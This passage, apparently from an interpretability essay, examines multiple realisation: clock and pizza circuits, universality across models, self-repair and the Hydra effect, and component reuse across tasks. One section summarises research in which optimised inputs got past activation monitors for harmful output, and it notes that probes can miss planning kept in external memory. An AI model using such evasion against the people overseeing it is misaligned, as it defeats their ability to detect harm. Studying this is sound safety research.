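No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some nearly are, and using several circles helps with these. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that are ten apart, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.93 on the second and 0.13 on the third, so the second circle can supply most of the answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b.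 With three circles it got 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles, and when they isolated a single circle in it, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

They also devised a score, distance irrelevance, to sort networks automatically. It is the variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A second score measures how similar the effects of nudging the first and second inputs are. It was 99% for the pizza network, as one would expect if that network simply adds the two points, and 33% for the other.

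A formula's fit to the logits is weaker evidence of mechanism than it may seem. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits made with the pizza formula, and vice versa. (The exact figure is 8/π², because |cos| averages 2/π and cos² averages 1/2.) Zhong and colleagues had compared both formulas on the isolated circles of their pizza network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%, which would have looked like a reasonable fit without the pizza formula for comparison.

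Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks' scores switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, but many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and in networks of two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

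### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us replace one hard question about a number with several easier ones. For example, we can find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number is 10 modulo 91, since no other number from 0 to 90 has both remainders.

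This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the true answer is the number that scores well on every circle. Suppose the answer is 30. Its nearest neighbours are 10 and 50 on the frequency-3 circle, 23 and 37 on the frequency-17 circle, and 26 and 34 on the frequency-44 circle. If we leave out the pizza's extra factor, the candidate 10 scores 0.99 on the first circle but 0.08 on the second, while 30 scores 1 on all three.

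McCracken and colleagues prove that a network can clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones with a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. They then trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves fitted to them without losing accuracy.

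McCracken and colleagues call the earlier mechanisms "different realizations of one algorithmic template", and compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. That still sounds like multiple realisation, described at a coarser grain. The coarser description is useful and goes some way to meeting Shapiro's challenge, since the logarithmic growth is true of both the clock and the pizza and isn't obvious from the task. But the template does not predict which sums a network will get wrong when only one circle is left, because that depends on whether the extra factor is present.

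An overlapping team later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with learned attention and with constant attention compute the sum in the same way, and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at the input to each first-layer neuron before the ReLU, which is close to

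cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants that training sets for that neuron. They then took all the neurons with the same frequency together. If φ = ψ in every neuron, their values trace out a flat disc as a and b vary, and the position on the disc is the sum of the two points on the circle. That is the pizza. If φ and ψ are independent, the values trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two numbers separate. Neither case gives the clock's circle.

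The team downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc in it. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in one of its groups of neurons. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable from those with constant attention by this kind of measurement.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the most famous example of two mechanisms for one task was partly a mistake about what one of the networks was doing. There are two reasons not to treat the matter as closed. First, Zhong and colleagues' two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85 on distance irrelevance, so a shared first layer does not make them alike all the way to the output. Second, the 2025 study found that a network without attention learned the torus when it received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja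 and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same family of shapes, since flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. But the flattening loses information that matters to the task. For the modulus 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, yet they land on the same point on the disc, which they don't on the torus. By Polger and Shapiro's conditions, the disc and the torus look like a better example of multiple realisation than the clock and the pizza.

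Distance irrelevance can't distinguish a clock network from a torus network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports scores between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained to add modulo 31 with several different learning rules, well above Zhong and colleagues' threshold of 0.6 for a clock. But a torus network should also score high, because its outputs depend very little on the difference between the inputs a and b.

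### Five ways for two circuits to be the same

Researchers can compare formulas for modular addition, but nobody has a formula for most of what a language model does, and it is less clear what would make circuits in two models "the same". An attention head's number within its layer doesn't help, because the numbering is arbitrary. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* points out that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is.

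Trott proposed five respects in which circuits can correspond, taking inspiration from neuroscientists, who have to compare brains that are all different. He then tested two of them on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it and supply the information that induction heads use.

| Axis | What has to match | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Not tested |
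| Developmental | When they appear in training | Strong match |
| Positional | Which layer, or what relative depth, they occupy | Weak match |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | Their region or geometry in the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

The test used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies trained from different random seeds, along with snapshots saved during training. Trott took four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. He gave every model ten English stories at 16 points in its training and computed, for each head, the average attention from a token to its predecessor:

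R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j.

Previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in nearly every model. Trott tracked the strongest such head in each model through training and compared the curves. Their average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their heads ended up more specialised. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable. In the smallest model, for example, it tended to be layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

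These correlations probably overstate the agreement, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The agreement on when the rise begins is more informative. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what their output does, so the heads could still differ in function across the 36 models.

He considers the objection that only function matters, and replies that it is probably the only axis on which circuits *must* match to count as doing the same thing. The other axes show how far the similarity extends, and agreement on them strengthens the claim that two circuits are the same. Induction heads do best by this standard. They pass the same behavioural test in many models, appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition depend on a previous-token head. But they are also unusually simple and closely tied to predicting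 the next token, so we shouldn't expect every circuit to recur as consistently across models.

### Retraining the same model

A more demanding comparison tests whether individual attention heads reappear in networks with the same architecture and training data. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs from different seeds, making 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each design the size of GPT-2 small.

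To score a head, they gave the same 100 prompts to two copies and recorded how much each token attended to each other token. They used cosine similarity to compare the head's attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the other copy, and kept the highest score. The head's stability is this highest score averaged over all the other copies. In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and dropped to about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and longer prompts lowered them.

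Even unrelated attention patterns have some similarity, because attention weights can't be negative, and several heads may share the same best match. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that the heads are 70% the same. Bali and colleagues also found that heads resemble one another more in the early and late layers than in the middle layers. A head is more likely to find a match when many of the candidates are similar, so the high scores in early layers are less impressive than they look. The drop in the middle layers still matters, because heads within a single model differ most in those layers, so a label for one particular head would be most informative there.

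Bali and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, removing less stable heads tended to do more damage than removing more stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. Training with AdamW, a version of the usual training algorithm that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. The degree of universality therefore depends partly on engineering choices that people make for other reasons.

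The residual stream was much more similar across copies than the heads were. The comparison is not quite even, because the stream measure ignores rotations while the head measure compares attention weights entry by entry. Still, it suggests that models with different heads can behave alike if those heads write similar information to the stream.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) helps explain what determines where a circuit forms. The study took one network with random weights and 144 heads and trained three copies of it, each with different initial token vectors, data order and tokenizer. All three copies learned induction, but no head was an induction head in more than one copy. When the starting network had already learned induction, from either English text or sequences of parts of speech, the three copies instead had nearly the same induction heads. Their overlap was 0.83 to 0.87 (the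 number of heads that two copies share, divided by the number that either has), and the shared heads were exactly the starting network's induction heads.

Two models adapted from one base model may share a circuit because they inherited it, so the match is weak evidence that training on language tends to produce that circuit. Induction heads are better evidence because they form repeatedly in networks that didn't inherit them, though in different places.

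### Comparing models without interpreting them

Each of these studies started from a component researchers could already recognise. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm when researchers don't know what that algorithm is. They define an interpretation as a high-level algorithm that explains a network's behaviour on a task, and an implementation as any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

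Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They find components that don't matter to the behaviour and remove or alter them. The altered network should still run the same algorithm, because everything the algorithm needs is intact. Their procedure, congruity, compares networks h₁ and h₂ as follows:

1. Make two altered versions of each network.
2. Measure the distance between versions by how badly a linear map turns the internal values of one into those of the other, in both directions.
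3. Add one point if the first version of h₁ is at least as close to its own sibling as to the first version of h₂. Add another point if the same is true of h₂ with the roles reversed.
4. Repeat n times and call the total s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks use the same algorithm, a version of one should be as likely to resemble the other network as to resemble its sibling. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and the congruity is close to 1. If siblings are always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

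The formula can give a congruity of 1 even when the distances separate the two networks perfectly. Suppose the versions of h₁ form a tight cluster and the versions of h₂ are scattered widely around it. Then h₁ is always closer to its sibling and h₂ never is, so s/n and the congruity are both 1. It would be safer to report the two comparisons separately.

Sun and Toneva first tested their method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and turned each into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between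 different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. It therefore reflected how similar two networks' algorithms were, as well as whether they were the same, even though the networks gave nearly the same answers.

Sun and Toneva next used the John-and-Mary task on models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Other researchers had already found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten versions of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the paired models' name-mover heads may be alike in some subtle way.

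The result agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but it doesn't show on its own that congruity detected the algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design details, and either difference could make internal values less alike across families even if the algorithm were the same. The hand-written transformers are better evidence on this point, because their variants differed in architecture too. A test on two separately trained model families with the same known circuit would help more.

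Sun and Toneva hope to save work by interpreting a small model in place of a large one when the two are equivalent on a task. On the John-and-Mary task, their results would allow them to study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B. They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, ordinary text prediction and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, where prediction presumably depends mostly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

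Their theory connects the distance between two networks' internal values, D, with the distance between two interpretations, d. They define d as the farthest that any implementation of one interpretation lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Under several assumptions they prove, in simplified form, that

(D − e)/(L + 1) ≤ d ≤ D + κ₁ + κ₂ + e′

e and e′ collect approximation errors, and L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the internal values. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation are spread. A vague interpretation has many very different implementations, which makes its κ large and the upper limit useless. In the extreme case, the interpretation specifies only which outputs the network produces for these inputs, and every network with the right behaviour implements it.

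So the answer still depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this, and say that the choice of alterations in the first step of congruity sets the level. Under their definition, the clock and pizza formulas are not equivalent, because a network that follows the pizza formula fails on opposite pairs and so does not implement the clock. At the level of McCracken and colleagues' template, however, networks that follow either formula implement the same interpretation.

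### Universal in what respect?

Two studies from 2026 propose narrower versions of the universality hypothesis. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code on several programming concepts. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers, and the circuits built up differently from layer to layer. The paper concludes that universality applies to which concepts get circuits, not to how those circuits are organised. The study covered only two models, so it couldn't establish whether the differences came from the data, the architecture or chance.

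*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied small transformers, up to Pythia-70M, and found that models trained from different seeds learn the same feature directions, up to a rotation. It predicts that tools based on activations, such as probes, will transfer between models better than tools based on weights or on ablating particular components. Rotation alone shouldn't count as a different realisation, because rotating every vector in the residual stream and adjusting all the weights to match would leave the network's computation unchanged, apart from details of the rescaling step. This is like changing the order of the neurons in the counting network. The disc and the torus differ in a more substantial way, because no rotation turns one into the other.

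The strongest form of the universality hypothesis holds that the same components do the same jobs in every model. This is false even for copies of one design trained on the same kind of data. There is much better support for a weaker form, which holds that training tends to produce mechanisms from a fairly small family, at predictable times but in varying places. Even this is established only for a few simple mechanisms in models that are tiny by today's standards. Someone who knows the name movers in GPT-2 small can reasonably look for heads with the same job in another model, but would have to locate them again. The different circuits in Pythia suggest that the heads around them may not work together in the same way.

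## Can one network do the same job by more than one route?

GPT-2 small has two kinds of head that detect the repeated "John", and backup heads that start moving names once the usual name movers are removed. A single trained network can therefore contain more than one mechanism for the same job. This makes ablation harder to interpret, because if a second mechanism takes over when an experimenter removes the first, the output may hardly change and the first may look unimportant. Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for part of the loss after an ablation. Several quite different processes can produce this measurement, even though the term suggests that the network keeps spare parts.

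### Direct and total effects

Suppose that, on some prompt, attention head A adds 3.0 to the logit of the correct word, head B in a later layer adds 0.5, and the rest of the network adds 1.0. When an experimenter ablates A, B's contribution rises to 2.6.

| | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
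| Logit | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two ways of measuring what A does. The total effect of ablating A is the change in the output when all later components recompute their values. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run, so that only A's own contribution disappears:

total effect = 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9

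direct effect = 1.5 − 4.5 = −3.0

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. In this example, self-repair is −0.9 − (−3.0) = 2.1 logits, which equals the increase in B's contribution. B therefore compensates for 70% of A's lost contribution.

The direct effect helps to explain where the right word's score came from in the intact network, while the total effect predicts what happens if someone deletes head A, so neither is A's "true" importance. Self-repair makes the total effect the smaller of the two, even though deleting A can also disrupt later components that use its output, which on its own would make the total effect larger.

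The table also shows why it helps to ablate components together. Removing A alone causes a drop of 0.9 logits and removing B alone causes a drop of 0.5, which add up to 1.4, but removing both causes a drop of 3.5.

### Causes that single ablations miss

In this example, ablating A still lowers the logit noticeably. But in an either-or arrangement like Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, component C needs a signal from only one of A and B, so ablating either head alone has no effect, while ablating both does. If the heads influence the output only through C, comparing direct and total effects doesn't reveal them either, because both effects are zero for each head.

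*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which most interpretability experiments rely. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened otherwise. But suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test the breaking depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and only her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed.

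Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption and argues that simple ablations would find the name movers but miss the backups. That is true only if the backups compensate incompletely. If they compensated fully, ablating the name movers would not change the model's output either, although measuring the name movers' direct effects would still identify them.

One remedy is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends patching in the opposite direction as well, which finds both heads when either one is enough.

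Varied prompts also help distinguish components that have similar effects. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both make country names more likely. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but not on a broad one.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. However, there was already good evidence of preemption.

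### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small and looking for heads that then did more. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report how well these heads compensate. Ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference on their prompts by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

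Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favours networks that still work without any one part. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers on the model's preferred answer changed.

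When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one case, attention layer 20 contributed more, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost. Later feed-forward layers also compensated. They lowered the score of the preferred answer in the intact model, but lowered it less after the ablation. When attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

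A toy model from the same paper separates the two responses. Component X outputs x, which is normally 3, and a later component adds f, so the result is x + f.

| | Rule for f | Intact result | Result with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Takeover | f = 0 if x is 3, otherwise f = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Ablating X has no total effect in either the takeover case or the erasure case, but a second component does X's job only in the takeover case. In the erasure case, a later component was cancelling X's contribution, so the ablation removes both the contribution and the cancellation.

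GPT-2 small seems to compensate for ablated heads in two ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the John-and-Mary task to two heads that normally lower the right name's score. Some other heads start contributing only after the ablation.

### Normalisation, erasure and spare heads

McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They found self-repair in several model families when they ablated late-layer heads, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes the model predicted the next token better without the head.

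Some of this self-repair occurred when Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in the very last layer, where no later head or neuron could respond. It came from a rescaling step called normalisation. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

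change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the right word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S is 2% larger than S′. Removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51 from the logit, but the rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the rescaling compensates for 58% of the head's contribution even though no other component has changed what it does.

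Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head contributes most, normalisation offsets about 30% of its direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. This part of self-repair is not evidence that the network has a second mechanism for doing the head's job.

The size of the effect also depends on how the experimenter removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero reduced S on all the tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the output with the head's output on other text reduced S on 91% of them. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting result of the unnatural internal states ablation can cause. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed.

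Individual neurons also contributed to self-repair through erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often offset a tenth or more of one head's direct effect, typically because it had counteracted the head before the ablation and did so less afterwards. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

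The backup name movers are a more plausible second route. Rushing and Nanda observed that these heads also move names in some ordinary text when nothing is ablated. On the John-and-Mary task, they start moving names if they receive the earlier residual stream that the name movers take as input.

A possible explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer acts to improve it. Several heads can do the same task. The earliest one does it and probably leaves a signal that it is done, so later heads do nothing. If an experimenter removes that head, a later one does the task instead. The hypothesis can't explain every head, though. Induction heads and previous-token heads, for example, did not seem to have replacements, although Rushing and Nanda checked this only informally.

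A second route may use the same mechanism as the first. If a backup head attends to a name and copies it, it differs from a name mover mainly in its position and when it acts. By Polger and Shapiro's conditions, it looks more like a spare copy than a different realisation. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads are a better example of one job done in different ways, because they use different information to detect the repeated name.

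### Opposition before any ablation

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for something like self-repair in intact models, where we would not expect it if self-repair were purely a reaction to damage. They ran models on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

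In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged around −0.2. Layers further apart mostly had a similarity near or above zero. So a layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has written. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

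Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposition to it, and the experimenter would record this as self-repair. But this effect can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, where researchers first noticed backup heads, is one of the two model families that lack the pattern.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the bolder claim that self-repair in general consists of opposition that was already present. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that suddenly switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the change gradually.

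Ahmad and colleagues had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the scores for "true" and "false". The researchers then set these neurons to various points between their values on the two statements in a pair, and called the position the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have their values from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between and carry no information about which of the two statements the model was given.

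At each dose, they measured how much a later component r helped the correct verdict. They proposed that this contribution follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the contribution at λ = 0, and γ_r is the slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, meaning that it helps the verdict more as the core neurons help it less. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at other doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be a perfect prediction). On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

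Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the true-or-false experiment because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The straight-line relationship also breaks down when the core neurons go beyond the values from the partner statement. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of 30%, which was a share of a head's direct effect on a single logit, measured on different text.

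A straight line doesn't settle whether a component is a second route, however. Here are two invented components with the same slope, γ = −2:

| | Normal (λ = 1) | Halfway (λ = 0) | Partner's value (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| own = 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| own = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The top-row component opposes the core neurons and contributes nothing once their information is gone. The bottom-row component seems inactive in the intact model but contributes 2 at the halfway point, so it must get information about the statement from somewhere else. It works as a backup, even though its response is perfectly linear. The slope measures how a component responds to the core neurons, but we also need its contribution at λ = 0 to know whether it could do any of their work without them.

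### Mechanisms that work side by side

An undamaged network can also use several mechanisms at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, regard this as one of the main differences between language models and human thinking. In their view, a model that has learned a compact circuit for a general rule may still use memorised fragments and crude statistical shortcuts alongside it.

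Mueller describes an example from work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Two mechanisms jointly produce this behaviour. One promotes the next item in any numerical sequence, and the other is a form of induction that copies from lists earlier in the same text. They should usually agree, but if an earlier list had skipped from 3 to 5, induction would promote "5". A test set made only of well-formed lists could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

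Two routes can also each supply part of the answer, as in addition. To add 36 and 59, one route could estimate that the answer lies between about 88 and 97, while another works out from 6 + 9 that the last digit is 5. Only 95 fits both. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported this kind of arrangement in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Neither the approximate route nor the exact route produces the sum alone, so they are not two realisers of addition. For 36 + 59, disabling the exact route should give answers near 95 with the wrong last digit. Disabling the approximate route should give answers that end in 5 but may be far too large or small. Accuracy would fall in both cases, so an experimenter would have to look at the kind of error to tell the routes apart. A model that could calculate 36 + 59 and had also memorised the answer would instead have two complete routes, and disabling one might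 cause no errors on that sum.

### Does this limit mechanistic explanation?

Matt Farr, an AI safety researcher, and several co-authors draw a much broader conclusion in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (2025), a series of posts on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. They think that the Hydra effect and a second finding reveal a "multiple realizability of neural computations", and that this makes what they call the causal-mechanistic paradigm a poor basis for safety. The paradigm is the belief that researchers can break an AI system into causal components and rebuild precise explanations of its behaviour from them.

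Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) studied monitors that read a model's internal values for signs of harmful output. They optimised inputs so that the model still gave harmful answers while its internal values looked harmless. These inputs got past the monitors almost every time. When the defenders retrained a monitor on all previous attacks, the attackers found a new way past it, more than 70 times in a row.

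According to Farr and colleagues, safety work of this kind assumes that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's tools to keep working, and that knowledge of this structure reliably supports claims about safety. They expect both assumptions to fail as systems become more capable. For example, a probe may detect planning inside a model but miss the same planning once the model has tools and keeps its plans in an external memory, which the probe doesn't cover.

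One reply is that researchers can find alternate routes by ablating components jointly. Gong and colleagues developed a method for this, conditional co-ablation, which measures how much the effect of ablating a component grows once a known mechanism is gone. In the first table, ablating B costs 0.5 logits while A is present and 2.6 after A is gone. That growth marks B as a possible backup. (Gong and colleagues measure the change across all the model's output scores, but the idea is the same.)

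Measurements on the intact network can miss a backup. For example, a neuron might output ReLU(2 − a), where a is the output of head A. While a is 3, the neuron outputs zero, and neither ablating it nor slightly changing its input has any effect. These measurements can't distinguish it from a neuron that is always inactive, yet it outputs 2 when a falls to zero.

On the John-and-Mary task, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining heads by this growth. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The 94% fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depended on which mechanism was missing. Performance on the task also dropped sharply when they removed the name movers and held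 the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs.

This is good evidence that a mechanism's replacements can be found once the mechanism itself is known. But the method only works if someone has already found that mechanism. Adding the heads found this way to the incomplete circuit reduced a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so the circuit was still missing a good deal.

Another reply is that compensation is itself a causal process that researchers can explain. The normalisation formula explains one part of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict, from the weights alone, which components would respond most strongly to the core neurons. The rank correlation between predicted and measured strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models, although the prediction did not distinguish components that opposed the core neurons from those that reinforced them. In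 Chinchilla, the response was roughly linear and mostly confined to a few layers. None of this suggests that the network can reorganise freely to offset an intervention.

These replies largely answer the argument from the Hydra effect. We can still explain each realiser when a job has several, and combining ablation with measurements of direct effects can often reveal that there is more than one. The replies are less effective against the argument from Bailey and colleagues' experiment, because there an attacker was searching for a route that the monitor had missed. The attacker was an outsider, not the model itself, but training a model against a monitor could create a similar pressure.

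Redundancy causes the most difficulty for claims that a model can no longer do something. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers need to find the mechanism that was active, and an unused backup matters little. But if they remove a mechanism for writing malicious code and conclude that the model can no longer write it, every other route matters, including ones that appear only after the removal or under unusual prompts. Joint ablation can show that such a route exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none.

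## Does a component keep its role when the task changes?

Besides ablating parts of a network on a fixed task, researchers can leave the network unchanged and vary the task. For example, they can test whether an attention head that copies names in sentences about John and Mary still copies words when the question is about the colour of a pencil.

A component's functional role has two parts, what it responds to and how its output affects later components, and either can change without the other. Suppose fact 1 has the value a and fact 2 has the value b. A head outputs a under the instruction "read fact 1" and b under "read fact 2", and a later component multiplies that output by g. We can find out what the head responds to by changing the facts and recording its output. We can find out how that output affects the later component by adding a small amount to it and recording the change in the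 later component, which is g times as large. Ablation doesn't separate the two parts. If a = 1 and b = 0, setting the head's output to zero changes the result under the first instruction but not the second, even though g is the same under both.

### One circuit for two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits that GPT-2 medium uses for two tasks, the John-and-Mary task and Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The prompt begins with a solved example, which is enough to make the model answer with one of the three colours.

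Of the 32 heads that mattered most to either task, 25 (78%) mattered to both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and mover heads copy the answer, but different heads control where the mover heads attend. In the John-and-Mary task, inhibition heads make them attend less to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads bring information about the object in question to the end of the prompt, which makes the mover heads attend more to its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers had no effect.

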